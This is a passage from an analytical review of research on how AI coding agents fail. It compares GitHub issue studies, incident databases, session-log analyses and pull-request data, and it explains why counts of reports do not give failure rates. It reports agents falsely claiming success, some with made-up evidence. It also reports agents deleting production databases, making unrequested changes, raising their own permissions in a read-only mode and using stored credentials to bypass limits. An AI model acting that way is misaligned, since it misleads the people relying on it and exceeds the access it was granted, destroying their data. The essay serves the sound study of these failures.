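Developers' reports mostly describe mundane faults rather than deceptions and deletions. The most common causes are faulty connections to other services (21.4%) and configuration problems (15.9%). In one issue, for example, Codex displayed a code change as text instead of applying it. Only 385 bugs (10.0%) came from the model's behaviour, including 145 in which it did not follow instructions. By symptom, there were 45 bugs in which the agent reported actions it had not carried out and 38 in which it made changes nobody had asked for.

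Both studies could have collected the same complaint from the same tracker, so their results differ largely because they had different rules for what to count. Zhang and colleagues did not normally treat a model's wrong answer as a bug, and they excluded problems caused by the user's own configuration. They also suspect that people report whatever stops them from working but correct poor output without reporting it. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded ordinary bugs and kept reports of harmful behaviour, so their percentages, including the 40.4% for broken instructions, are shares of those reports and not of all user complaints.

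The bug study also casts doubt on their decision to leave out six agent frameworks whose trackers were full of tool problems. The same objection would apply to the Claude Code tracker, which probably supplied most of their data, because Zhang and colleagues attributed only about 7% of the Claude Code bugs to the model's behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues found that many failures that users blamed on the tool came from hidden errors or missing feedback after earlier commands. A model that receives no sign of a failure may continue as if the command had worked. Some of the 86 cases of "deception" could have started this way, but the issues rarely include full session logs, so nobody can tell how many. Such logs can show what output the model had received before it reported success.

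### Failures in test projects

Developers usually file issues about dramatic failures. Columbia DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, looked for failures that are easier to miss. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, and recorded everything that went wrong up to November 2025. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns.

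| Pattern | An example |
|---|---|
| Appearance | A calendar shows its days in one long column instead of a grid |
| State of the application | A reordered to-do list ends up in the wrong order |
| Business rules | A shop calculates a discount wrongly |
| Data management | A program looks up a ticket by the wrong kind of identifier |
| Outside services | The agent invents a password instead of asking for one |
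| Security | Ordinary users receive answers from private code |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same set-up steps |
| Awareness of the codebase | The agent writes a standard calculation from scratch instead of using a library |
| Error handling | A program fails without telling the user |

Few people would report a failure like the discount error. The shop's rule was 10% off any order above $40, but the agent could instead write code that takes 10% off each item above $40. A customer buying two $30 items should pay $54 but would pay $60. The program still runs, so nobody notices the mistake until a customer checks the total. A developer who notices it will correct the code and has little reason to report it to Anthropic.

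The error-handling failures that Columbia DAPLab found resemble the false claims in the GitHub issues. In a journal app, a button was supposed to summarize the day's entry. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the request failed, and the app showed the user a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". The false report of success came from the program the agent wrote, not from the agent's message to the developer.

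None of the nine patterns is the deletion of a live database. This is unsurprising because the researchers were building new applications, which had no customers or years of user data. Its absence is not evidence of whether the five tools would delete real data.

### Failures that reach an incident database

By contrast, most cases in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public collection, come from the press. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws 695 incidents from the two collections. It defines agents broadly and includes chatbots, voice assistants and a Tesla on Autopilot, so most of its cases do not involve programming.

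Wang and colleagues classify an incident by what the people involved could know, stop or undo, not by what the agent did, so their 12 modes cut across the GitHub labels. The PocketOS deletion would count as a destructive operation in the GitHub study, but they use it to illustrate "no timely intervention" because it took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to react. They use the Replit case to illustrate "insufficient control" because Lemkin's freeze had no effect. The outage involving Amazon's Kiro is their example of "overextension of delegated authority". They say Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip a rule that two people must approve a change to production.

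This approach makes it easier to see what a user was missing. While clearing the cache of one project, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted everything on a user's drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang and colleagues classified this failure as "No effective repair", which suggests making the agent delete through the recycle bin, whereas "Destructive operation" would only describe the command.

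The most common failure mode in these reports is the boundary violation, with 261 incidents, in which an agent does more than the user understood they had asked for. In 152 incidents, a failure went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or people. In one case, the agent in Lovable, a tool for building websites, wrote a login check that blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. More than 170 applications shipped with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

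The authors sorted incidents into low and high autonomy by whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. All 12 modes occurred in both groups, but 54 of the 60 "no timely intervention" incidents were in the high-autonomy group. The authors rightly draw no conclusions about frequency from this. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed about 230 incidents overall. All 23 fitted the existing modes, so the list of modes looks more reliable than the counts.

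### What vibe coders write about

In vibe coding, a person has a language model write software and gives the code little attention. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, reviewed blog posts, forum posts and media articles about it. They kept 101 of 154 sources and extracted 518 passages about people's motives, their experiences and how they checked the results.

Most of the writers were attracted by speed, and most found the resulting code fast but flawed. Many skipped testing, accepted the output unchanged, or asked the AI tool to check its own work. These accounts describe what the person was doing, which the GitHub labels largely leave out. An agent's false claim of success does more damage to someone who can't read the code, and Fawzy and colleagues worry about people who can build a product but can't debug it.

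The finding about testing partly reflects the selection rules. The reviewers looked for accounts with little or no testing and excluded experienced developers who had supervised the tool carefully, so their sample was unlikely to include many people who tested thoroughly. Their summary also calls the 518 passages first-hand, but their method allowed reporters' comments on other people's vibe coding, so not all of the passages would count as practitioner reports.

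### Modes that survive a change of source

Every collection of failures includes agents that did something other than what the user asked, whether the researchers read issues, built test projects or searched the press. Every collection also includes failures that look like success, such as a false message, a hidden error or a login check that nobody tested. Loss of context appears in the GitHub issues and in Columbia DAPLab's test projects, where agents made more mistakes as the number of files grew. Since these failure modes recur across sources, they are unlikely to be one research team's invention or the result of one user group's habits.

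How often dramatic deletion appears depends much more on the source. It requires an agent with access to valuable data, and it attracts reports and journalists. Wrong discounts and repeated code can occur without such data or access, and researchers find them when they examine the finished program themselves. When researchers look for bugs, faulty connections to outside services are the most common problem. The issues and the incident databases are the better starting point for deciding how to protect a production database, while the test projects are more informative about the quality of an agent's code.

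Almost every study would give Ines's 640 lost bookings a different label. On GitHub, the case would count as a destructive operation and probably also as a false assurance, because the agent told her that the test data was cleaned up. Wang and colleagues might classify it as an undetected failure. In a test project, the researchers would have noticed that the agent misunderstood the business rule for yearly passes. Zhang and colleagues would probably have excluded the case because Ines had pointed the settings file at the wrong database herself.

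## Why the number of reports does not give a failure rate

Researchers can classify the loss of Ines's 640 bookings only if it reaches a catalogue, and most failures probably never do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, any of which could exclude Ines's case.

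| Filter | What has to happen | How Ines's case could stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | Members assume they forgot to book |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | Ines blames the new booking form |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | She closes the terminal without saving the session |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | Her employer asks her to keep quiet |
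| Capture | The database picks up the report | She posts on a small forum that no editor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The editors call it a configuration error |

The losses at each filter multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the failures arriving at each of the six filters get through. Then 1.6% of all failures reach the database. If 60% get through each filter the following year, 4.7% reach it, and the number of records triples even though the agents fail as often as before.

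Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to be the most likely to be reported, such as a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates, especially if it clearly involves AI and the victim is vocal, well resourced and English-speaking. Biased algorithms that end up in court have a moderate chance of being reported. Their example of the harm least likely to be reported is a credit-scoring model that penalises everyone in certain postcodes, in a country where people don't speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

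None of these examples involves a coding agent, but the PocketOS deletion closely matches the easy case. It was sudden and dramatic, and the owner wrote well and contacted reporters. If an agent miscalculated a shop's discount, the error would usually go unreported because nobody would notice it.

### Three numbers in one count

A count of reports combines how much people use the agents, how often the agents fail, and how often a failure gets through the funnel. As a product:

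expected reports = sessions × failure probability × probability that a failure is recorded

In this invented example, an agent becomes more popular and more reliable while its users become readier to report trouble.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 20 million |
| Failure probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Share of failures recorded | 5% | 15% |
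| Expected reports | 5 | 15 |

The number of reports triples while the failure rate halves. Someone who sees only the report counts in the bottom row would probably conclude that the agent had become three times as dangerous.

Knowing the number of sessions would help, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing what share of failures were reported. Five reports from 10 million sessions could mean one failure per 100,000 sessions if 5% of failures were reported, or one per 2 million if all were. If the five reports are genuine and describe separate failures, the agent failed at least once per 2 million sessions on average.

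Trends are a little easier to estimate than levels. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. If 5% of failures were recorded in both years, the proportional change in reports would match the proportional change in failures, and dividing by the growth in sessions would give the change in the failure rate. That is a lot to assume for coding agents, because a famous deletion probably makes other users quicker to recognise and post about their own.

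The researchers tried the method on conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Matching database entries rose much faster, from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers found that the OECD's 85 entries described one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The monitor groups articles in a four-day window, so a later article about an old case can become a new entry.

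The falling share is uncertain because it relies on OpenAI's figures for how often its own models responded badly, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbot. They give only 58.6% weight to their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Still, this rough estimate separates the growth in use from the growth in harm, which the database entries cannot do.

### The rising count from X

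In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of posts on X, incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of only 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use this comparison to answer the objection that people were simply posting more. They also compare the growth in incidents with the growth in posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction, which rose by a factor of 1.3, from 151,683 to 192,479. The share of screened posts with credible evidence of misbehaviour rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

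This answers part of the objection well. If people had only become more inclined to complain about AI, all these numbers should have grown at roughly the same pace. A statistical test also makes it very unlikely that a few unusual days caused the rise.

But neither group of posts measures how much people used agents. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 gives about 2.9, and a near-tripling in agent sessions could account for that without any change in the failure rate. Such growth is plausible because OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several companies released models for agent work over the following months. If people began posting fuller screenshots, the incident count would also rise faster than the number of posts, because a post needed clear evidence to score 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changed reporting could explain the rise,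 and write that their method cannot reliably track how prone models are to scheme.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* leaves out these reservations. Its title refers to a rising tendency, but the study counted reports, and the tendency is only one of the factors that determine their number. The article also describes the incidents as "scheming", although many of them met only the study's wider definition of scheming-related behaviour.

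The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, puts July's total at over 300 incidents, nearly double June's. That implies a little over five incidents a day in June, about half the rate of February and March. If these counts measured a failure rate, agents would have become twice as reliable by June and lost the whole improvement within a month. New models may have contributed to the swing, but so could a busy month for AI news or a change in the search.

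Eastern Eye (2026) reports that by August 2026 the centre had counted more than 1,600 incidents that year, most of them posted by software developers using AI at work. The centre thinks this total is too low, and it is almost certainly right, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises it as important and posts it on X. If the size of the undercount changes from month to month, the trend is uncertain too.

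### Why there is nearly always a story

Suppose an agent deletes a live database once in a million sessions, and people run 5 million sessions. Each session has a 0.999999 chance of ending without a deletion. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all 5 million end without one is 0.999999 to the power of 5 million, or about 0.0067. So the chance of at least one deletion is about 99.3%.

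If the agent were ten times worse, deleting a database once in 100,000 sessions instead of once in a million, the chance of at least one deletion somewhere would be practically 100%. Learning that a deletion has happened somewhere is therefore hardly any reason to believe the higher failure rate over the lower one.

With 5 million sessions, the agent deletes five databases on average, but the public hears about a deletion only if it becomes a story. If each deletion had a 5% chance of becoming one, the chance of at least one story would be about 22%. If each had a 60% chance, it would be about 95%. When a live database is emptied and its owner is angry, the chance of a story is probably closer to 60% than 5%. The number of sessions also keeps growing, which makes at least one story more likely.

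Real sessions aren't fully independent. A faulty update can make an agent fail for hundreds of people on the same day, and at the same average rate, this clustering makes a period with no failures more likely. An individual developer who runs 1,000 sessions with this agent has about a 0.1% chance of losing a database, so nearly everyone who has read about such a deletion will never experience one.

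### The registry's 24%

In 336 of the Agent Incident Registry's records, a generative AI system, such as one built on a language model, acted as the agent. Of these, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share describes their collection and not the risk of using an agent, so it is not a failure rate. Each of the 336 records exists because somebody published something, and the registry has no records of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

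The 24% is uncertain even as a description of what people publish. A standard 95% interval runs from 20% to 29%, but it treats each record as a separate draw, and many records come from the same website and reflect its owner's interests. To allow for this, the team drew a random sample of whole websites 10,000 times, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculated the share each time. This widened the interval to 15–38%.

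One security researcher's independent site supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records, and none of the 75 involves realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166). The share therefore depends partly on how much a few sources publish.

The share of entries involving harm also seems to rise with the agent's independence, from 8% for assistants and for agents that need approval to 54% for fully autonomous ones. The registry's own breakdown suggests that this rise comes from the different mix of entries at each level, rather than from independence itself. Real-world attacks and failures usually involve harm, while demonstrations and disclosed weaknesses rarely do.

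| Level of independence | Records | Began as real-world events | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Needs approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns rise almost together. Among real-world events alone, there is no clear trend in how often harm occurred. It occurred in 6 of 7 cases for assistants, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous agents and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of origins, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

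Autonomy may still be dangerous. If fully autonomous agents cause more accidents, more of their records will begin as accidents, and adjusting for the records' origins would hide a real effect. Agents that need approval are especially hard to judge because only two of their records began as real-world events. Perhaps there are so few because approval prevents most harm and, as Kumar and colleagues note, people seldom report controls that work. Or perhaps the search found few such agents for some other reason.

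### What a single report can establish

One report can establish that a failure is possible if it is authentic and attributes the failure to the right program. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call such cases "proofs of existence". In one, OpenAI's Codex was running in a read-only mode. Its reasoning mentioned the restriction, but it then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. In another, Google's Gemini was in a mode that allowed only planning and reportedly started a second agent that could make changes. If either report is genuine, developers can't assume that the mode involved always prevents changes, whether it fails once in a hundred sessions or once in ten million.

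A report of a failure also shows how bad a similar one could be. Grigorev's account, for example, shows that backups may not survive when an agent can run Terraform with full access. But a report doesn't show how bad failures usually are. Most of the harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X was minor or easy to reverse, even though people had thought these cases worth posting.

Sometimes the path to the failure is also clear, as with the junctions that led to the 48,000 files. One user on X asked a coding agent to create a demo account with realistic data. The agent used stored credentials to add a paid subscription to the production database, bypassing the app's limits on free accounts. Another user twice asked Claude Opus 4.6 to confirm that it had saved some files. It confirmed both times, but the files existed only in the text the model was working from, and they were lost when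 the program shortened that text.

Readers can check in a few minutes whether the same failure could happen in their own project by looking for stored credentials or for the files on the disk. This check doesn't require a failure rate, but choosing between two agents does. If two agents are equally reliable and their failures are reported equally often, the one with ten times as many sessions will have ten times as many reports.

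### Success stories have the same problem

Reports of success are selective too. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the productivity figure that its sources repeat most often comes from a single two-hour exercise. GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers write a small web server in JavaScript, and those using GitHub's assistant, Copilot, finished 55% faster. The experiment was reasonable, but a short, self-contained task is weak evidence about months of work on an old codebase.

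People who praise an agent may also misjudge what it did for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by the research organisation METR in which sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had made them faster.

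*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a study that found a similar mismatch. The 106 professional developers in the study reported higher productivity after using AI regularly at work, but automatic measurements, such as lines of code, showed no significant change. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, so the developers could still have been right.

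METR's trial used the tools of early 2025, and the new trial that METR began in August 2025 to update the result was itself affected by selection. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put others off. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

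The raw results now point to a speed-up of 18% for developers from the original trial and 4% for new recruits, though both intervals include zero. According to METR (2026), the true speed-up is probably larger, because the tasks on which AI helps most never entered the experiment. Similarly, a search for horror stories on X misses the ordinary sessions in which an agent did its job.

Unreported failures bias the count in the other direction, making agents look more reliable than they are. For example, a developer may post about an online shop that an agent built over a weekend, then learn months later from a customer's complaint that the shop applies the wrong discount. The original post will still count as a success. These biases have different causes and affect different claims, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

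### How programmers weigh experience against evidence

Programmers relied heavily on personal experience long before they had coding agents. For *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (2016), Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird sent a survey to about 2,500 people at Microsoft, and 564 replied. Respondents rated 16 claims about software, such as that code reviews reduce defects, and ranked the sources of their strongest opinions. Personal experience came first, followed by colleagues, managers and trade magazines. Research papers came fifth, ahead only of "other".

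The researchers then compared one belief with project data. Developers on an operating system tended to think that teams spread across several places write worse code, while developers on a web service tended to disagree. Both projects had about 8,000 developers in over 100 buildings. Distance had very little effect on quality in the data from both projects.

Devanbu and colleagues suspect that memory is partly to blame, because people remember emotional events better than routine ones. They imagine a developer who once struggled to repair a colleague's bad bug fix, has forgotten the many fixes that caused no trouble, and now argues that all bug fixes are risky. The same could easily happen to someone who has lost a database to an agent. But experience isn't always misleading, since the claim with the strongest support in the survey, that code reviews improve quality, is also among the best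 supported by research.

Widely shared beliefs can be wrong too. Many programmers believe that a bug becomes exponentially more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. A study of 171 industry projects found no evidence for this, according to *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019). *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) cites a literature survey that found only ten papers that actually tested the belief, of which five supported it and five did not.

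Better evidence may not change many minds. *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (2020) describes an analysis of a discussion among developers at one company, who said they wanted evidence but were much choosier about what they would accept. *Empirical Software Engineering* (2018) complains that people often judge claims by the "number, faith, and vocal energy of their protagonists", which is roughly what a story's reposts on X measure.

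Unlike a collection of stories, a developer's own record includes the sessions that went well, but it can be too small to rule out rare failures. Someone who has run 500 sessions without losing data can be fairly sure that the agent destroys data in fewer than one in 100 sessions, because at that rate the chance of 500 sessions without a loss would be less than 1%. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, about 61% of developers would still get through 500 sessions without a loss. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 sessions without a loss, and would have to check each one for damage that the agent didn't report.

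## What session logs and pull requests add

Few developers have enough sessions to measure how often rare failures happen, but researchers can pool sessions from many developers. Some tools save each session as a log, with the user's messages, the agent's replies and many of the commands it ran, and some developers publish these logs with their code. The logs include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can use them to estimate what share of sessions fail, which they can't do from incident reports alone. The logs also include failures too minor for anyone to write a post about.

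### Finding failures in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 14,789 were recorded with SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files in the project folder. Some users upload these files to GitHub with the rest of the project, and the researchers found them using GitHub's search. The other 5,785 sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of sessions by developers who had agreed to public logging. Developers worked in a code editor such as Cursor in 12,231 of the sessions and in a terminal, mostly with Claude Code, in the other 8,343.

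Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. They used GPT-5.4 to read each session as a whole, because a complaint may make sense only alongside an earlier instruction, and required it to support each failure with quotations. It proposed 29,896 episodes, then rejected nearly half of them in a second pass. Many of the rejected episodes involved something the developer hadn't minded, or a task marked as never done that might have been done without appearing in the log.

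That left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and accepted 93%. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average. The method therefore seems to find most failures that developers objected to.

It would miss Ines's lost bookings. She believed her agent when it told her that the test data was cleaned up, so her log contains the output showing 640 deleted rows but no objection. If she complained in a new session the next day, the model would read that session without the earlier one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are more likely to be missed than others. Developers tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may fix a small coding error themselves without telling the agent. Baumann and colleagues found that people deleted 29.8% of their agents' code before saving the work to the project. Some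 of them had probably changed their minds, but others were cleaning up failures that don't appear in the chat.

### The seven forms

| Form | Share of the 16,118 episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken instruction | 38.33% | Told to make a minimal change to one database column, the agent plans a full migration |
| Misread request | 26.95% | Asked to split a list into pages, it builds endless scrolling |
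| False report on its own work | 22.58% | It confirms that a feature is complete, and the feature fails on first use |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | It adds a test that expects the wrong year |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | It says that the files causing an error don't exist |
| Unrequested action | 10.20% | Asked why a slide is in landscape format, it changes the format |
| Faulty command | 2.87% | It joins two commands with a symbol that the user's terminal doesn't accept |

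The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes have more than one label. Broken instructions appear in 49% of the episodes in terminal sessions and 32% of those in editors, while faulty code appears in 8% of terminal episodes and 23% of editor episodes. The type of tool may not explain these differences, since the two groups also used different agents for different work.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while broken instructions and false reports grew as a share of all episodes. Because the overall rate fell, these failures did not necessarily become more frequent. The fall may partly reflect a shift towards terminal sessions, which have fewer episodes per message and became more common towards the end of the period. That shift would lower the combined rate even if neither editor nor terminal sessions improved. Tang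 and colleagues check the shares separately for editors and terminals, but they report only a combined trend for the overall rate.

### Cause, cost and repair

The most common cause in the study, at 36.49%, is "instruction-following failure". The label means that the agent didn't follow a clear instruction and the log shows no more specific reason, so it mostly restates the failure, like the leading cause in the study of GitHub issues. In another 26.85% of episodes, the model could not determine a cause. The remaining causes are more useful. The developer's request was vague in 15.36% of episodes, the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project in 11.11%, and it did more than the developer had asked in 9.47%. It lost track of something said earlier in only 4.30%. People also found causes hard to judge. Two researchers who labelled 100 episodes separately agreed on the cause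 in 65% of them.

The developer lost only effort or trust in 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes, which is the study's best-known figure. This is a share of episodes, not sessions, and it doesn't mean that agents worked safely 90.50% of the time. In another 8.44% of episodes, the agent did damage that was easy to undo, such as breaking a build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. The paper's summary contrasts the 90.50% with "irreversible system damage", which could lead a reader to think, wrongly, that the other 9.5% were irreversible.

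In one of the 11, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent's change to the Terraform configuration for Cognito, the Amazon service that held the user accounts, replaced the whole account store. The developer wrote, with a lot of swearing, that this had destroyed existing users' data and that the agent's next change would have deleted the store again. Other agents published a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's git history and deleted unsaved work.

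The count of 11 is rough because the model's severity labels matched the researchers' agreed labels in only 64% of a sample. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, so it could have been far higher than 0.07%.

The logs show a repair in only 1,504 episodes, perhaps because developers report problems more readily than they confirm fixes. In 91.49% of these episodes, the agent made the repair after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that safety depends on the developer's oversight, but their method nearly guarantees the result because it doesn't count cases where an agent noticed and fixed its own mistake before anyone complained.

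### From episodes to a rate

Tang and colleagues do not report what share of sessions contained a failure. Dividing their 16,118 failure episodes by 20,574 sessions gives an average of 0.78 per session, but a long session can contain several, so this does not mean that 78% of sessions had one. They report 0.132 episodes per user message in editors and 0.051 in terminals.

Another of their results makes a rough estimate possible. If a session contained a failure, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing one too. If it did not, the chance was 33.6%. The share of failures among all these later sessions must lie between the two figures. If that share, *p*, stays the same from one session to the next, then:

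*p* = 0.519*p* + 0.336(1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of about 41%, so developers objected to at least one failure in between a third and a half of sessions that followed an earlier one.

The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In a later edition of SWE-chat, with almost 18,000 sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. That is nine times the rate Tang and colleagues give for terminals. Baumann and colleagues counted every correction, rejection or report of a problem, while Tang and colleagues looked only for episodes that materially held up the work, and could count several complaints about one problem as one episode. Estimates of how often agents falsely report success vary just as much. The shares in the May study work out at about 18 such episodes per 100 sessions, but Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by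 the Transluce Docent Team that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

All these rates describe people who chose to publish their sessions. Tang and colleagues think early adopters are over-represented, and private projects and company work under-represented. A firm is unlikely to publish the log of an agent that has access to its customers' data, so the sessions where a mistake would do the most harm are probably missing. Sessions that developers abandon may be missing too. A language model gave the SWE-chat sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and never recorded, and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

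### Pull requests that maintainers did not merge

Agents also submit pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers merge into the project or reject. On public projects, anyone can see both outcomes, so researchers can calculate what share of an agent's pull requests were rejected.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects that more than 100 users had starred, or bookmarked. Maintainers merged 71.48% of them overall, including 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make a program faster. The unmerged requests tended to be larger and to fail more of the project's automatic checks.

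To find out why maintainers rejected pull requests, the researchers sampled 600 unmerged ones across the five agents and read the 562 that were still accessible.

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it | 228 |
| Another pull request already covered the work | 142 |
| It failed the automatic build or tests | 99 |
| The code was incorrect or incomplete | 34 |
| The maintainers didn't want the feature | 24 |
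| It contained only set-up or test changes | 13 |
| The agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| Wrong description, wrong branch or licence problem | 13 |

Ehsani and colleagues write that most of the unmerged pull requests in their sample failed because reviewers abandoned them, but the count is 228 of 562, or 41%. Nobody looked at the code in those requests, so it may be good or bad. A visible fault in the code was the reason for 133 failures, or 24%. Maintainers did not merge 28.5% of all the agents' pull requests. If the sample were typical of those, maintainers would have turned down about 7% of all the agents' pull requests because of such a fault. This estimate is rough because the sample doesn't match each agent's share of the total.

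Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, drew on the same dataset but kept only requests on which a person had commented. Of 353 rejected requests, 35.7% had clearly failed, 31.2% were rejected through project routines, such as closing duplicates, and 33.1% had no visible reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that 67.9% of the rejected requests in another sample had no clear feedback from a reviewer. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists 23 requests where the fault lay with the company that runs the agent, including one in which Copilot had reached its usage limit.

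Raw rejection rates can therefore mislead people choosing between agents. Peralta and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 46% of pull requests by the coding agent Devin and 29% of those by OpenAI's Codex. But only 24% of Devin's rejections in the sample were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying the two rates for each agent gives clear failures in about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. The samples are too small to show that Codex does worse than Devin, but these estimates leave little reason to rank it far ahead.

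A merged pull request isn't always a success either. Reviewers had to give feedback or correct the code themselves in 15.4% of the merged requests that Peralta and colleagues read. Pull requests also show little of what else an agent did. If an agent deleted a database before submitting a flawless bug fix, the pull request might show only the fix.

### How early a run goes wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked for the step where an agent's work goes wrong. They used 1,794 runs, 1,184 of which failed, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work from the command line and automatic tests check the result. The runs combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three programs that let a model run commands. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and settled every label.

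They marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, which led to the failure; the "lock-in", after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign of trouble. The median run length was 27 steps, with the median decisive error at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first sign at about step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was just one step, so the chance to recover was shorter than the difference between their median positions suggests.

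In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent proceeded as if the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the problem came at step 23, when a git command returned an error because the folder was not a repository.

The researchers placed lock-in at step 6 of that run, but the agent could presumably still have copied the finished site into the right folder at step 23. Zhao and colleagues explain that lock-in means only that the agent did not recover afterwards. The annotators also knew how each run had ended. So the study is good evidence that errors start early and stay hidden for a while, but not that recovery was impossible once they became visible.

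In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed, or could have checked it, but ignored or misread it. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption. Ines's agent made this kind of mistake when it assumed that every booking without a payment was fake. A lack of knowledge or ability caused 32.8% of the failures, and obstacles in the computer's set-up caused most of the rest.

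Agents also corrected many errors without help, which a study of developers' objections can't detect. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often, but agents responded to a signal before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, usually starting at or after lock-in.

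These percentages are not rates for real work, because benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and no user who can correct the agent partway through, for example when it is working in the wrong folder. Most of the models also date from 2025, so newer agents may fail less often or in different ways.

### Stories and logs compared

Instruction violations are the most common failure in both the GitHub issues (40.4%) and the session logs (38.33%). This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures depend on users objecting and much of the data in both comes from Claude Code. False claims of success are better supported because they also appear in the benchmark runs, where no user had to notice them.

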